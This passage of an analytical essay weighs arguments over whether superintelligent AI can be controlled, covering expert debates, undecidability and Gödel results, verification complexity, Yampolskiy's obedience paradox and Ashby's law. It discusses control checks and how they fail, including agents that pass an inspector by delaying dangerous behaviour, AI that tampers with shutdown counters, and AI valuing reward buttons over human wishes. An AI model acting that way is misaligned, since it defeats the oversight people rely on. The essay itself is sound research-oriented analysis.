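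The starting point matters far more. If *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is zero, someone who starts at 90 per cent ends at about 88, and someone who starts at 10 per cent ends at about 8, so they still disagree almost as much as before.

All these figures also concern the possibility claim rather than the practical claim. Suppose there is a 44 per cent chance that control is possible and, if it is, a 25 per cent chance that companies will find a method and use it in time. The chance that they keep control is then 11 per cent. Yudkowsky is pessimistic mainly about whether companies will find and use a method in time.

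### LeCun and the turbojet

On 22 June 2023, LeCun, then at Meta, and Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto. LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* records that 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion in the opening vote.

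In an interview with The Hub recorded before the debate, LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". People have trouble imagining how to make a human-level AI safe, he said, because nobody has invented the architecture for one, and asking for a safe one now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. In his view, engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. They would also build machines with no desire to dominate. Evolution gave that desire to humans, baboons and chimpanzees, he said, but not to orangutans.

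The turbojet comparison is a good explanation of why there is no proof of control, since nobody can prove that a machine is safe before it has been designed. But not knowing the design should also limit LeCun's confidence. He told his interviewer that he had a potential solution but didn't know whether it worked, because nobody had built it. A few sentences later, he said that he had a solution and so was not worried.

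Tegmark, whom The Hub interviewed for the same programme, described dangers that don't require any desire to dominate. People have driven species to extinction as a by-product of clearing rainforest to make money, and an AI pursuing some other goal might treat people the same way. He also expected that companies, armies and governments that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that didn't, until people had lost control without any AI rebelling.

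LeCun answered all such worries by saying that if it turns out people can't build a safe AI, "we're just not going to build it". The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want something close to this, but they and LeCun differ over whether it requires a prohibition. He thought nobody would buy dangerous machines, and he mentioned nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft, as promising technologies that people had abandoned for safety reasons. Orion is an awkward example for him because governments had a good deal to do with its end. The spacecraft was to be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, and the project ended soon after a 1963 treaty banned such explosions in space.

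LeCun's own description of existing AI poses the most serious difficulty for his position. He called large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, "intrinsically unsafe", and said they would remain so even if scaled up to human-level intelligence. He was not alarmed, because he didn't believe scaling would achieve this, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace these models within five years. He still holds this view, and left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that is developing an alternative. But his five years run out in June 2028, and in October 2026 the leading companies still rely on language models. If one of them reaches superintelligence that way, the system will be unsafe by LeCun's own account, so his reassurance depends on his forecast about which technology will succeed.

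### Mitchell and the dumb superintelligence

Mitchell regarded extinction scenarios as speculation, and worried that they distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. She also thought that many of them were incoherent, because they involved an AI clever enough to defeat all of humanity but not clever enough to realise that people never wanted what it was doing. She had made much the same objection in the *New York Times* in 2019, when she argued that a machine without humanlike common sense would not be superintelligent.

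Her objection works well against stories in which disaster follows from a misunderstood order. A superintelligence that was told to cure cancer and killed everyone who might get it could hardly have misunderstood the request. But it might understand perfectly well and not care. A swindler is good at his job because he knows exactly what his victims want. Yudkowsky's distinction between ability and motive therefore also counts against the optimist. Just as we can't assume that a capable AI would throw off its constraints, we can't assume that an AI that understood people's wishes would follow them unless its designers had made it want to.

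### Belrose and Pope's one per cent

Belrose and Pope accept some burden of proof themselves. In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), they gave positive reasons to expect that AI can be controlled. The main one is that developers can read and alter every number inside an AI, a kind of access nobody has to another person's brain. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts all those numbers directly to improve performance. Belrose and Pope argued that if an AI devoted some of its circuitry to a secret plot, training would tend to repurpose that circuitry for the task.

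The safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He welcomed their essay as a substantive contribution but was much more pessimistic. He pointed out that a person can keep a secret desire for years, while thinking millions of other thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. Belrose questioned the comparison with brains. She also denied that her and Pope's case depended on future AI resembling a language model, and said it held in a wide range of scenarios as long as developers aligned the AI by adjusting its insides directly.

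Direct access to the numbers is less helpful if developers can't tell what they mean. Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, agreed that access was a reason for hope but said there was "a huge gap" between having the numbers and understanding them, which researchers were closing only slowly. Pope answered that this missed the point of their argument. Gradient descent can indeed change an AI's behaviour even if nobody understands how the AI works.

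But training can only select for what the training data reveals. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks imagined an AI that learns from people pressing a thumbs-up button. If people press it exactly when they are happy, an AI that values their happiness and an AI that values the button being pressed will behave identically throughout training. Marks didn't think it was obvious which one gradient descent would produce. The two would behave differently only once they had a chance to press the button themselves or force someone else to press it.

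For a superintelligence, that might be too late. *Quick takes* argues that developers can form a theory of how an AI will behave once it sees real ways to subvert humanity, and can test the theory in simulations, but that the final test is reality. If the theory is wrong, it argues, nobody will be there to press thumbs-down and retrain the AI. Marks, in his comment on Byrnes's post, was "very optimistic" about staying safe with systems not much smarter than people, but was unsure whether Belrose and Pope meant to discuss smarter ones. The disagreement is largely about whether evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. Pope has argued that it does. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that he won a $50,000 prize in 2023 for an essay arguing against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas and its behaviour no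 longer fits human values.

Even if Belrose and Pope are right, they have not met Bengio's standard of an infinitesimal risk. As Byrnes notes, they put the risk that AI causes human extinction at 1 per cent and called it "a tail risk worth considering". Someone could accept every argument in their essay and still think a 1 per cent chance of extinction is far too high.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on risk estimates

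Narayanan and Kapoor object to all such numbers, high or low. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but AI has caused no extinctions to count. A physicist can calculate from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory of superintelligence. That leaves expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38 per cent.

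That record may not help much with rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance that none of them happens is 90 per cent if the second forecaster is right, but still 37 per cent if the first is right. A hundred questions would not reliably show which forecaster to believe, and nobody has a record of a hundred comparable questions about extinction.

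From this they concluded that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this principle, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI, and a survey of experts' guesses, such as the one Bengio cites, does not meet it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) restated and extended the position. It described AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and it favored making society more resilient over trying to stop the technology from spreading.

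In 2006, Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. He thought AI was more worrying because people had no statistics they could use to assign it a small annual probability of catastrophe, as they do for asteroids. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody knows that it is small, and a government that permits superintelligence is also acting on a belief that reasonable people reject.

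A government can also assign the burden of proof without estimating the risk. American law forbids a company to sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. The regulator doesn't first have to estimate the probability that the untested drug is deadly. A government could treat superintelligence the same way, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of risk estimates would not apply to such a rule.

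They could reasonably reply, though, that a drug company knows what trials the regulator expects, while nobody can yet describe a trial that a superintelligence would have to pass. Until somebody does, the requirement is in effect a ban, and its supporters would have to justify the drawbacks of a ban.

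## Do undecidability theorems show that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

The impossibility claim is about every superintelligent design, and computer scientists already have theorems with that kind of reach. They proved that no program can answer certain questions correctly about every other program, and several papers apply these theorems to superintelligence. (Yampolskiy's own proof, which starts from the order "Disobey!", is of a different kind.)

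### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Solving the halting problem requires a method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that prints the numbers from one to ten stops, while a program that prints every whole number runs forever. Running a program and waiting isn't enough, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop later.

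Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem. Suppose a programmer claims to have written one, called Halts. We can write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as input and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". If we give Contrary its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts it will do, so Halts is wrong about at least one program.

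*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a library catalogue that predicts which books will have sequels. If one author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts, its prediction about her can't be right.

Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. His theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. But "never harms anyone" is a property of behaviour, so if someone could define harm precisely, the theorem would imply that no algorithm can sort all programs correctly into harmful and harmless ones.

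### From halting to harm

The best-known application to superintelligence is *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, which Manuel Alfonseca, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and five colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal. They assume for the sake of argument that people can express a perfectly reliable control strategy in a programming language. The strategy needs two procedures:

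- Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D. It answers "true" if running R on D would harm people, and "false" if it would not.
- Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm answers "true", and lets it run if Harm answers "false".

To show that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm. Its input is another program, T, together with an input I for that program. HaltHarm has two steps:

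1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms people.

T runs in isolation from the outside world, so it harms nobody. If T stops, HaltHarm moves on to the second step and people come to harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the second step. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I.

Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program stops, they would use Harm to check whether HaltHarm would harm people when given that program. Turing proved that nobody can solve the halting problem, so nobody can write Harm.

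This result is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that it has at least one instruction that harms people. Containing it would then require handling every case the theorem covers, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

### What the theorem proves

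The theorem proves that no single checker is right about every program. Let K stand for a checker and R for a program together with its input. Then

∀K ∃R (K fails to give the right answer about R).

This differs from the false claim that there is some program no checker gets right, ∃R ∀K (K fails to give the right answer about R). Any given program, run on a given input, either harms people or does not. One checker could answer "harmful" to everything and another "harmless" to everything, and one of them would be right about that program. We may not know which one, so neither is useful, but they show that a question about a single program can't be undecidable. Undecidability requires a question about an infinite class of programs.

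Alfonseca and colleagues accept that Turing's result does not mean that nobody can predict whether a particular program will halt. Their example is the "busy beaver", a simple program that starts with a blank tape and writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size, but people can do so for a given size, using methods that must become more complicated as the size increases.

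When their paper came out in 2021, nobody knew how many steps a machine with five internal states could run before stopping, because about 40 such machines had not been shown either to stop or to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration of amateurs and professionals settled all of them. They proved that the longest-running five-state machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps, which solved one more case of a problem that no algorithm can solve in general.

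### Checkers that err on the side of caution

The proof also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if people have a strategy that blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that blocks a single harmless action fails to meet this definition, even if nobody is hurt.

People who care mainly about safety could use a more cautious checker, which blocks every program unless it can prove the program harmless. It might spend an hour looking for a proof and block the program if it found none. Here is how it would deal with three small programs:

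- Greeting prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The example comes from CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.
- Countdown counts from ten to zero and then runs HarmHumans().
- Goldbach goes through the even numbers from four upwards and tests whether each is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, it runs HarmHumans().

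| Program | Does it harm people? | What the cautious checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | No | Allows it |
| Countdown | Yes | Blocks it |
| Goldbach | Nobody knows | Blocks it |

Greeting is easy to prove harmless because it contains no harmful instruction. Goldbach harms people only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and since nobody has proven the conjecture, the checker blocks the program. If the conjecture is true, blocking the program is a mistake, but the only consequence is that people can't use a harmless program.

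This checker always decides within an hour, and it never lets a harmful program run as long as its definition of harm is right and its proofs are sound. The theorem implies only that it must block infinitely many harmless programs. If it blocked only a finite number, programmers could add a list of those exceptions and have a perfect checker, which Turing's theorem rules out.

The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly judge, for every machine, whether it is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case, people will face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in these judgments. This is true of the judgments taken together, but every error can be the rejection of a harmless machine. People would lose the use of some harmless machines without ever approving a harmful one, so the theorem doesn't show that some risk of harm must remain.

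It also doesn't show how much usefulness we must give up for safety. A checker that blocks everything is safe but useless. Sometimes, though, we can have safety while giving up almost nothing. Goldbach's programmer could replace HarmHumans() with an instruction to print the number, and the checker would then allow the program to do the same mathematical work. Or she could keep the harmful instruction but make the program stop at 4 × 10^18. This version is provably harmless because mathematicians have already checked every even number up to that point by computer.

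A cautious checker could block much more useful work from a superintelligence, because the system's most valuable plans might be too complicated for anyone to prove harmless. A company that used the checker would then fall behind a competitor that didn't. This is an economic reason to doubt the practical claim, and it doesn't follow from Turing's theorem.

A more powerful computer would not make the checker exact. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, considers a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given ordinary program stops. That machine still could not solve the halting problem for machines with the same device. A superintelligent checker would face the same limit and could get around it in the same way, by blocking whatever it can't prove safe.

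### The Cambridge reply

CSER responded because many press reports had presented the theorem as a proof that nobody can design a safe, complex AI. CSER accepts the mathematics and traces its core to Rice, but objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while people who build an AI want to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proven Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, researchers have proven that a particular operating system correctly implements its specification.

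The reply also challenges the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER answers that this doesn't lead us to regard people as unpredictable in principle, since they choose what to work on.

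Simulating a program is also different from carrying out its instructions. An accountant could work through HaltHarm on paper, including the line "harm people", without harming anyone. The proof applies only if the superintelligence actually does whatever the program tells it to. But we would not need a sophisticated checker to know that such a machine was dangerous, because anyone could give it Countdown.

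Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. In their view, an AI that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but this claim about which designs would be useful doesn't follow from the theorem. A general programming language also doesn't make every program written in it unpredictable, since programmers can write Greeting in the same language as HaltHarm.

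The Cambridge reply goes too far when it says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Goldbach is only a few lines long, and nobody has been able to predict whether it will stop. The unsolved five-state machines were smaller still. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from such examples that a superintelligence would be harder to predict because it would be vastly larger. Size alone doesn't make a program hard to predict, since a program with a million instructions to print the letter A is very easy to predict. But developers produce today's leading AI systems by training, without choosing a structure that makes proofs easy.

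The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. CSER grants that complex programs can have unintended, hard-to-foresee consequences, and calls this "a great potential source of risk". Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody has proven that opening a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but say computability theory can't settle the question.

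### Building from parts that halt

In a peer-reviewed paper, Melo and colleagues also accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that designers should build safe systems from proven parts instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. If every basic part has a desirable property, and every permitted way of combining parts preserves it, then every system built this way has it too, however large.

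They illustrate this with halting. A single layer of a simple neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. The same is true of a stack of 100 such layers.

If a network always finishes and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, people could in principle test all 2^*L* possible inputs, but in practice this would take too long. An input of 100 bits, or about 12 typed characters, has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

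Melo and colleagues therefore suggest that a second program, which they call the judge, examine each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects the output, the system releases a harmless default answer instead. The judge has to run only once for each answer, and nobody needs to understand how the network produced the answer. The judge works like the cautious checker, but it examines outputs instead of whole programs.

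The guarantee that a system will halt is easy to lose. A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends the text, and nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers impose a maximum length. If they build an agent that calls the model repeatedly, the agent might never finish, even though each call does. An outside counter that shuts down the agent after a fixed number of steps would restore the guarantee.

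*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, shows why the counter must stop the agent and not just observe it. For any program, someone can write a "slow copy" that wastes a chosen number of steps and then does exactly what the original does. If the original is dangerous, an inspector who watches only those first steps will see nothing wrong. The preprint also finds that checking an agent's safety is decidable under a set of constraints, but that lifting any one of them makes it undecidable.

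Melo and colleagues also propose to make the AI want to stop. They would have it maximize

U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*),

where R(*s*) is its reward for reaching state *s* and C(*t*) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. But this works only if the AI really pursues U. Whether an AI pursues the aim that its designers gave it is the very thing they were trying to verify. The outside counter works whatever the AI wants, provided that the AI can't tamper with it.

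Guaranteeing that a program halts achieves less than their title suggests. Suppose a program takes an even number greater than 2, tests whether it is the sum of two primes, and runs HarmHumans() if it isn't. The program halts on every input, but proving that it is harmless on every input would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. Whether programs that always halt are harmless becomes decidable only if the size of the input is also limited, as it is in their neural network.

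They acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that a system can be guaranteed to halt without being aligned. They also say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. If a superintelligence proposed a new drug, the judge would have to determine from the chemical formula whether the drug would harm people. It could reject every drug it couldn't assess, but those might be the ones people wanted a superintelligence for.

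### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most ambitious recent argument on the other side in an unreviewed preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that limiting systems to finite, halting machines doesn't solve the problem. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, such as every finite network of points and lines. Gumbau Mezquita treats each possible arrangement of hardware and environment as a finite structure, and concludes from this theorem that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them.

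The program that tests one even number at a time illustrates his point. People can check any given number, but that doesn't give them a way to check all numbers at once. However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a general method for every statement, and particular statements can still be proved. For example, one can prove that a greeting program is harmless on every computer, however large.

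This part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument also does not apply to a single fixed design. He grants that people can decide whether any specific, fixed finite system is safe by searching through all its possibilities, but objects that the search can be hopelessly long, as it is in chess, which has about 10^44 positions. That is a serious practical problem, but it does not make the question undecidable.

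He also argues that an AI able to rewrite itself might become unsafe after people have checked it. He represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). He proves that for some such rules, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the rule changes its safety status. He infers from this that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be. He concludes that people can certify the lasting safety only of a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

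The inference fails. Suppose Φ replaces every program with the same unsafe program. This rule satisfies the conditions of his theorem. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ changes its safety status, because that depends on whether the program was safe to begin with. But anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be.

A system that keeps changing can also be certified as safe. For example, a program could print the number 1, then rewrite itself to print 2, then 3, and so on forever. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but it would obviously be harmless. If the first version of a system is safe and every permitted change preserves safety, then every later version is safe. Melo and colleagues make the same argument about parts rather than successive versions.

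Gumbau Mezquita concedes that if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, his theorem may no longer apply, though the system loses some of its ability to improve itself. He could reply that such a system isn't general, because he defines general intelligence to include unrestricted self-modification. But he doesn't show that an AI needs this freedom to be superintelligent. The preprint still gives designers a good reason not to build an AI that can rewrite itself without restriction.

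Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another would not help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and therefore just as hard to certify. This argument doesn't account for how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one. A simple program can check every step of a proof that took a mathematician ten years to discover. Some efforts to build verified AI rely on this difference, and Gumbau Mezquita himself describes a scheme in which the AI must supply a proof before it acts. He notes that checking remains fast but the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

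His last theorem concerns verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a limited number of inputs. For any such verifier, he constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a sound warning about testing, but it doesn't apply to someone who can read the program. Anyone who reads the text of Greeting can see within a few seconds that it is harmless on every input.

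### Safe but unprovable

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem has a different kind of consequence, because it can apply to one particular program. A theory here is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list, then it can neither prove nor refute some statements. Such a theory also can't prove its own consistency.

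We can turn this into a statement about safety with a program called Contradiction, which goes through all possible proofs in Peano arithmetic and runs HarmHumans() if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and if they are right, Contradiction never harms anyone. But proving it harmless requires proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which cannot be done within Peano arithmetic. A checker that approved only programs proven harmless in Peano arithmetic would therefore block Contradiction, however long it searched for a proof.

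A checker that accepted proofs in standard set theory would allow it, because set theory is stronger and proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Someone could then write a similar program that searches for a contradiction in set theory, and the new checker would have to block that one. So for each theory there is a harmless program that the theory can't prove harmless. But no one has shown that any single program is harmless and that no reasonable theory can prove it harmless.

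Gumbau Mezquita infers that a verifier based on a fixed theory will either fail to certify some safe systems or issue false certificates. This is correct, and the cautious checker faces the same choice between losing usefulness and losing safety. To conclude that nobody can prove any superintelligence safe, he would have to show that the safety of *every* superintelligent design is one of these unprovable statements. Contradiction is hard to verify because its author deliberately tied its behaviour to the consistency of a theory, which an engineer who wanted a certificate would avoid doing.

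*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), another preprint, applies a similar limit to AI systems' own reasoning. It proves that, under its definitions, a deterministic AI that is accurate and trusted can't match human reasoning about whether a specific program stops on a specific input. In one version of the result, the program can be proved to stop, but the AI can't determine that it does.

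Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in their peer-reviewed article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). They argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI is mathematically unattainable. However, they rule out only *full* controllability, and think people could keep "some degree of soft controllability" by having AI agents with different aims counterbalance one another.

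Their experiments do little to support this remedy. They ran ten ethical debates among proprietary language models and ten among open ones, and analysed 1,029 comments. The open models expressed more varied opinions, and provocative agents changed their views more often. But a group of AIs that disagree about ethics isn't necessarily easier for people to control, and might be harder.

### How hard are the decidable cases?

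Even when a safety question is decidable, the answer may take too long to compute. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, an unreviewed preprint from November, collects several results of this kind. Computer scientists group problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them can grow as the problems get bigger:

- Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. If a network has a harmful input, it is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but finding it may require an enormous search.
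- Verifying that a sufficiently expressive AI meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings. Here the task is to establish that there is *no* harmful input. The result comes from Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, also an unreviewed preprint.
- Checking whether a finite system satisfies a requirement about its behaviour over time is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows moderately, but the time may grow exponentially.
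- Checking simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. Even the memory needed can grow exponentially.

Nobody knows a method that solves every NP-complete, coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Researchers have proven that no such method exists for EXPSPACE-complete problems.

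Großmann adds that these are worst-case results, which "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". For example, solving Sudoku puzzles of any size is NP-complete, yet millions of people solve the ones in the newspaper. They can do so because those puzzles are small and the people who set them choose ones that a person can solve.

Yao claims that verification remains coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances". His tolerance ε is a distance between inputs, and he defines a system as robustly safe with tolerance ε only if it is safe on every input and on all inputs within ε of it. Because this definition allows no failures, hardness results for it don't establish how hard it is to verify that failures are rare, which is the question that matters for bounded-risk control.

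Großmann defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a general guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases too. He is right about inputs, since a superintelligence that is safe on all but one input could still cause a catastrophe if it received that one. But the results he cites also concern the worst case across systems, and a developer only needs a method that works for its own neural network. Developers can therefore try to design systems that are easy to verify, though nobody has yet shown that a system designed this way could become superintelligent.

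## Do arguments from paradox, control theory and evolution show that control is impossible?

The undecidability theorems limit what a checker can determine about programs in general, so they leave open whether people could control a particular superintelligence. Some researchers have therefore sought a proof that control is impossible for every design, arguing from a paradoxical command, control theory, natural selection and the meaning of the word "superintelligence".

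### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's own proof, in *On Controllability of AI*, starts from explicit control, under which an AI carries out orders almost literally. Suppose someone gives such an AI the order "Disobey!" To obey, it would have to disobey, and by disobeying it would do what the order demands. Let *d* be the order "Disobey this order" and O(*x*) mean "the AI obeys order *x*". Then

O(*d*) if and only if ¬O(*d*),

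which is a contradiction. So no AI can obey every order that someone might give it. Yampolskiy took his inspiration from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

This proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to a soldier. If a sergeant shouts "Disobey this order!", a private can't comply, however willing he is. But he will still march, halt and hand over his rifle when told to, and nobody would say the sergeant had lost control of him. The paradox doesn't arise with a lift, because it has a button for each floor and none for "disobey". An AI's designers could limit the commands it accepts in the same way, or have it answer "invalid order", as a calculator shows an error when someone divides by zero.

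The proof assumes that controlling an AI means having it obey anything phrased as an order. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order that merely can't be fulfilled, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The two differ logically, but no action would count as complying with either, so the person giving the order loses nothing when the AI doesn't comply. People can still direct, correct or stop the AI as long as it obeys when they next tell it to stop.

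He also suggests a longer version, "disobey my orders", which need not be paradoxical. An AI can't obey this order, since it would then have to disobey it too. But the AI can disobey it without contradiction by continuing to obey all the others, which is probably what its owner would want.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses the same paradox to argue against complete control, which it defines as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. But an AI that always answers "invalid order" is predictable and safe in this scenario, so the paradox doesn't rule out even complete control as Haider defines it. The paper also gives other arguments, including the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, and concludes that people should pursue risk management and accept a small error rate, which amounts to bounded-risk control.

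### Protected or respected

Yampolskiy makes a different argument against delegated control, where the AI decides what is good for people. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy argues that present-day humanity would reject the values of humanity after a very large number of such improvements, which might even include a preference for extinction. An AI that served this improved humanity would be in conflict with the people now alive, who would be neither safe nor in control. Yampolskiy regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control, and concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

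The argument is weakest where he says that an adviser with our values would not be very useful, so an ideal adviser must have different ones. A doctor can want exactly what her patient wants, which is for him to get well, and still be useful because she knows more medicine. Yudkowsky's proposal may well be dangerous, but an AI could know more than people without having different aims.

Yampolskiy also calls increased autonomy "synonymous with decreased safety". But some fighter jets have a system that takes over and pulls up if the pilot passes out and the plane is about to hit the ground. This gives the plane more autonomy and makes the pilot safer, and the pilot can override it when awake. More autonomy might still mean less safety at much higher levels of capability, but that would need an argument, since it doesn't follow from the meaning of the words.

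He thinks malicious users are particularly difficult to deal with because making an AI safe from their control also takes control away from everyone else. But a bank can keep burglars out of its vault without locking out its own staff. The difficult case is when the malicious people are the ones with authorized access, and that raises the question of who should control the AI, not whether anyone can.

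Safety and control trade off to some extent. An AI that refuses to help its users make nerve gas gives them less control than one that helps. But if it refuses only one order in a million, they keep control over the rest. Yampolskiy's formal claim is only that people can't have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", which is compatible with having a great deal of both.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

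Control theorists call a system controllable if a control signal can move it through all its possible configurations, and Yampolskiy points out that even fairly simple systems can be uncontrollable in this sense. But people don't need to be able to put a system into every configuration to keep it safe. A train driver can't make his train go sideways, yet he has enough control if he can keep to the speed limit and stop at red signals.

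A more promising result for the pessimists is the law of requisite variety, which limits what a controller can achieve with a given number of responses. It comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes the law as "a very simple theorem of information theory".

Suppose heavy rain can add any whole number of units of water, from one to ten, to a reservoir. The operator knows how much is coming and can release 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 units. If seven units flow in, she releases six and the reservoir gains one. If eight flow in, she again releases six and it gains two. She can always limit the gain to one or two units, but she can't make it the same every time, because that would take ten different releases and she has only five.

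*Ashby Ch 11* explains that *r* disturbances met by *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes, so ten inflows met by five releases leave at least 10/5 = 2 levels. This holds only if the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes, the operator chooses just one release for each inflow, and nothing else affects the level. To reach the minimum of two, she must know the inflow before she chooses, and her five releases must be suitable.

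If the reservoir has a spillway, an opening that carries away all water above a certain height, the first condition fails. When the reservoir is full to that height, the level returns to the same point after any of the ten inflows, and the operator doesn't have to do anything. *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such passive protection by including a term K for "buffering":

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

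Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances and V(R) is the variety of the responses, both on a logarithmic scale. E stands for the "essential variables", which the controller tries to keep steady.

The number of responses someone needs therefore depends on which variables are essential. Suppose all that matters is whether the town below the dam floods, which happens only if the water rises by three units or more. The operator can then release eight units every time. The level will vary a lot, but it will never rise by more than two units, so one response is enough for all ten disturbances.

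Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would face nearly infinite possibilities, so it would need to be creative to respond safely to all of them, and that nobody can control a system that creative. This assumes that each situation needs its own response, but one response can work in many situations. An AI could stop and wait for instructions whenever it was unsure, and people could cut its power in response to many kinds of misbehaviour. People would need different responses only for differences that affect safety, and there could be far fewer of those than there are things a superintelligence can do.

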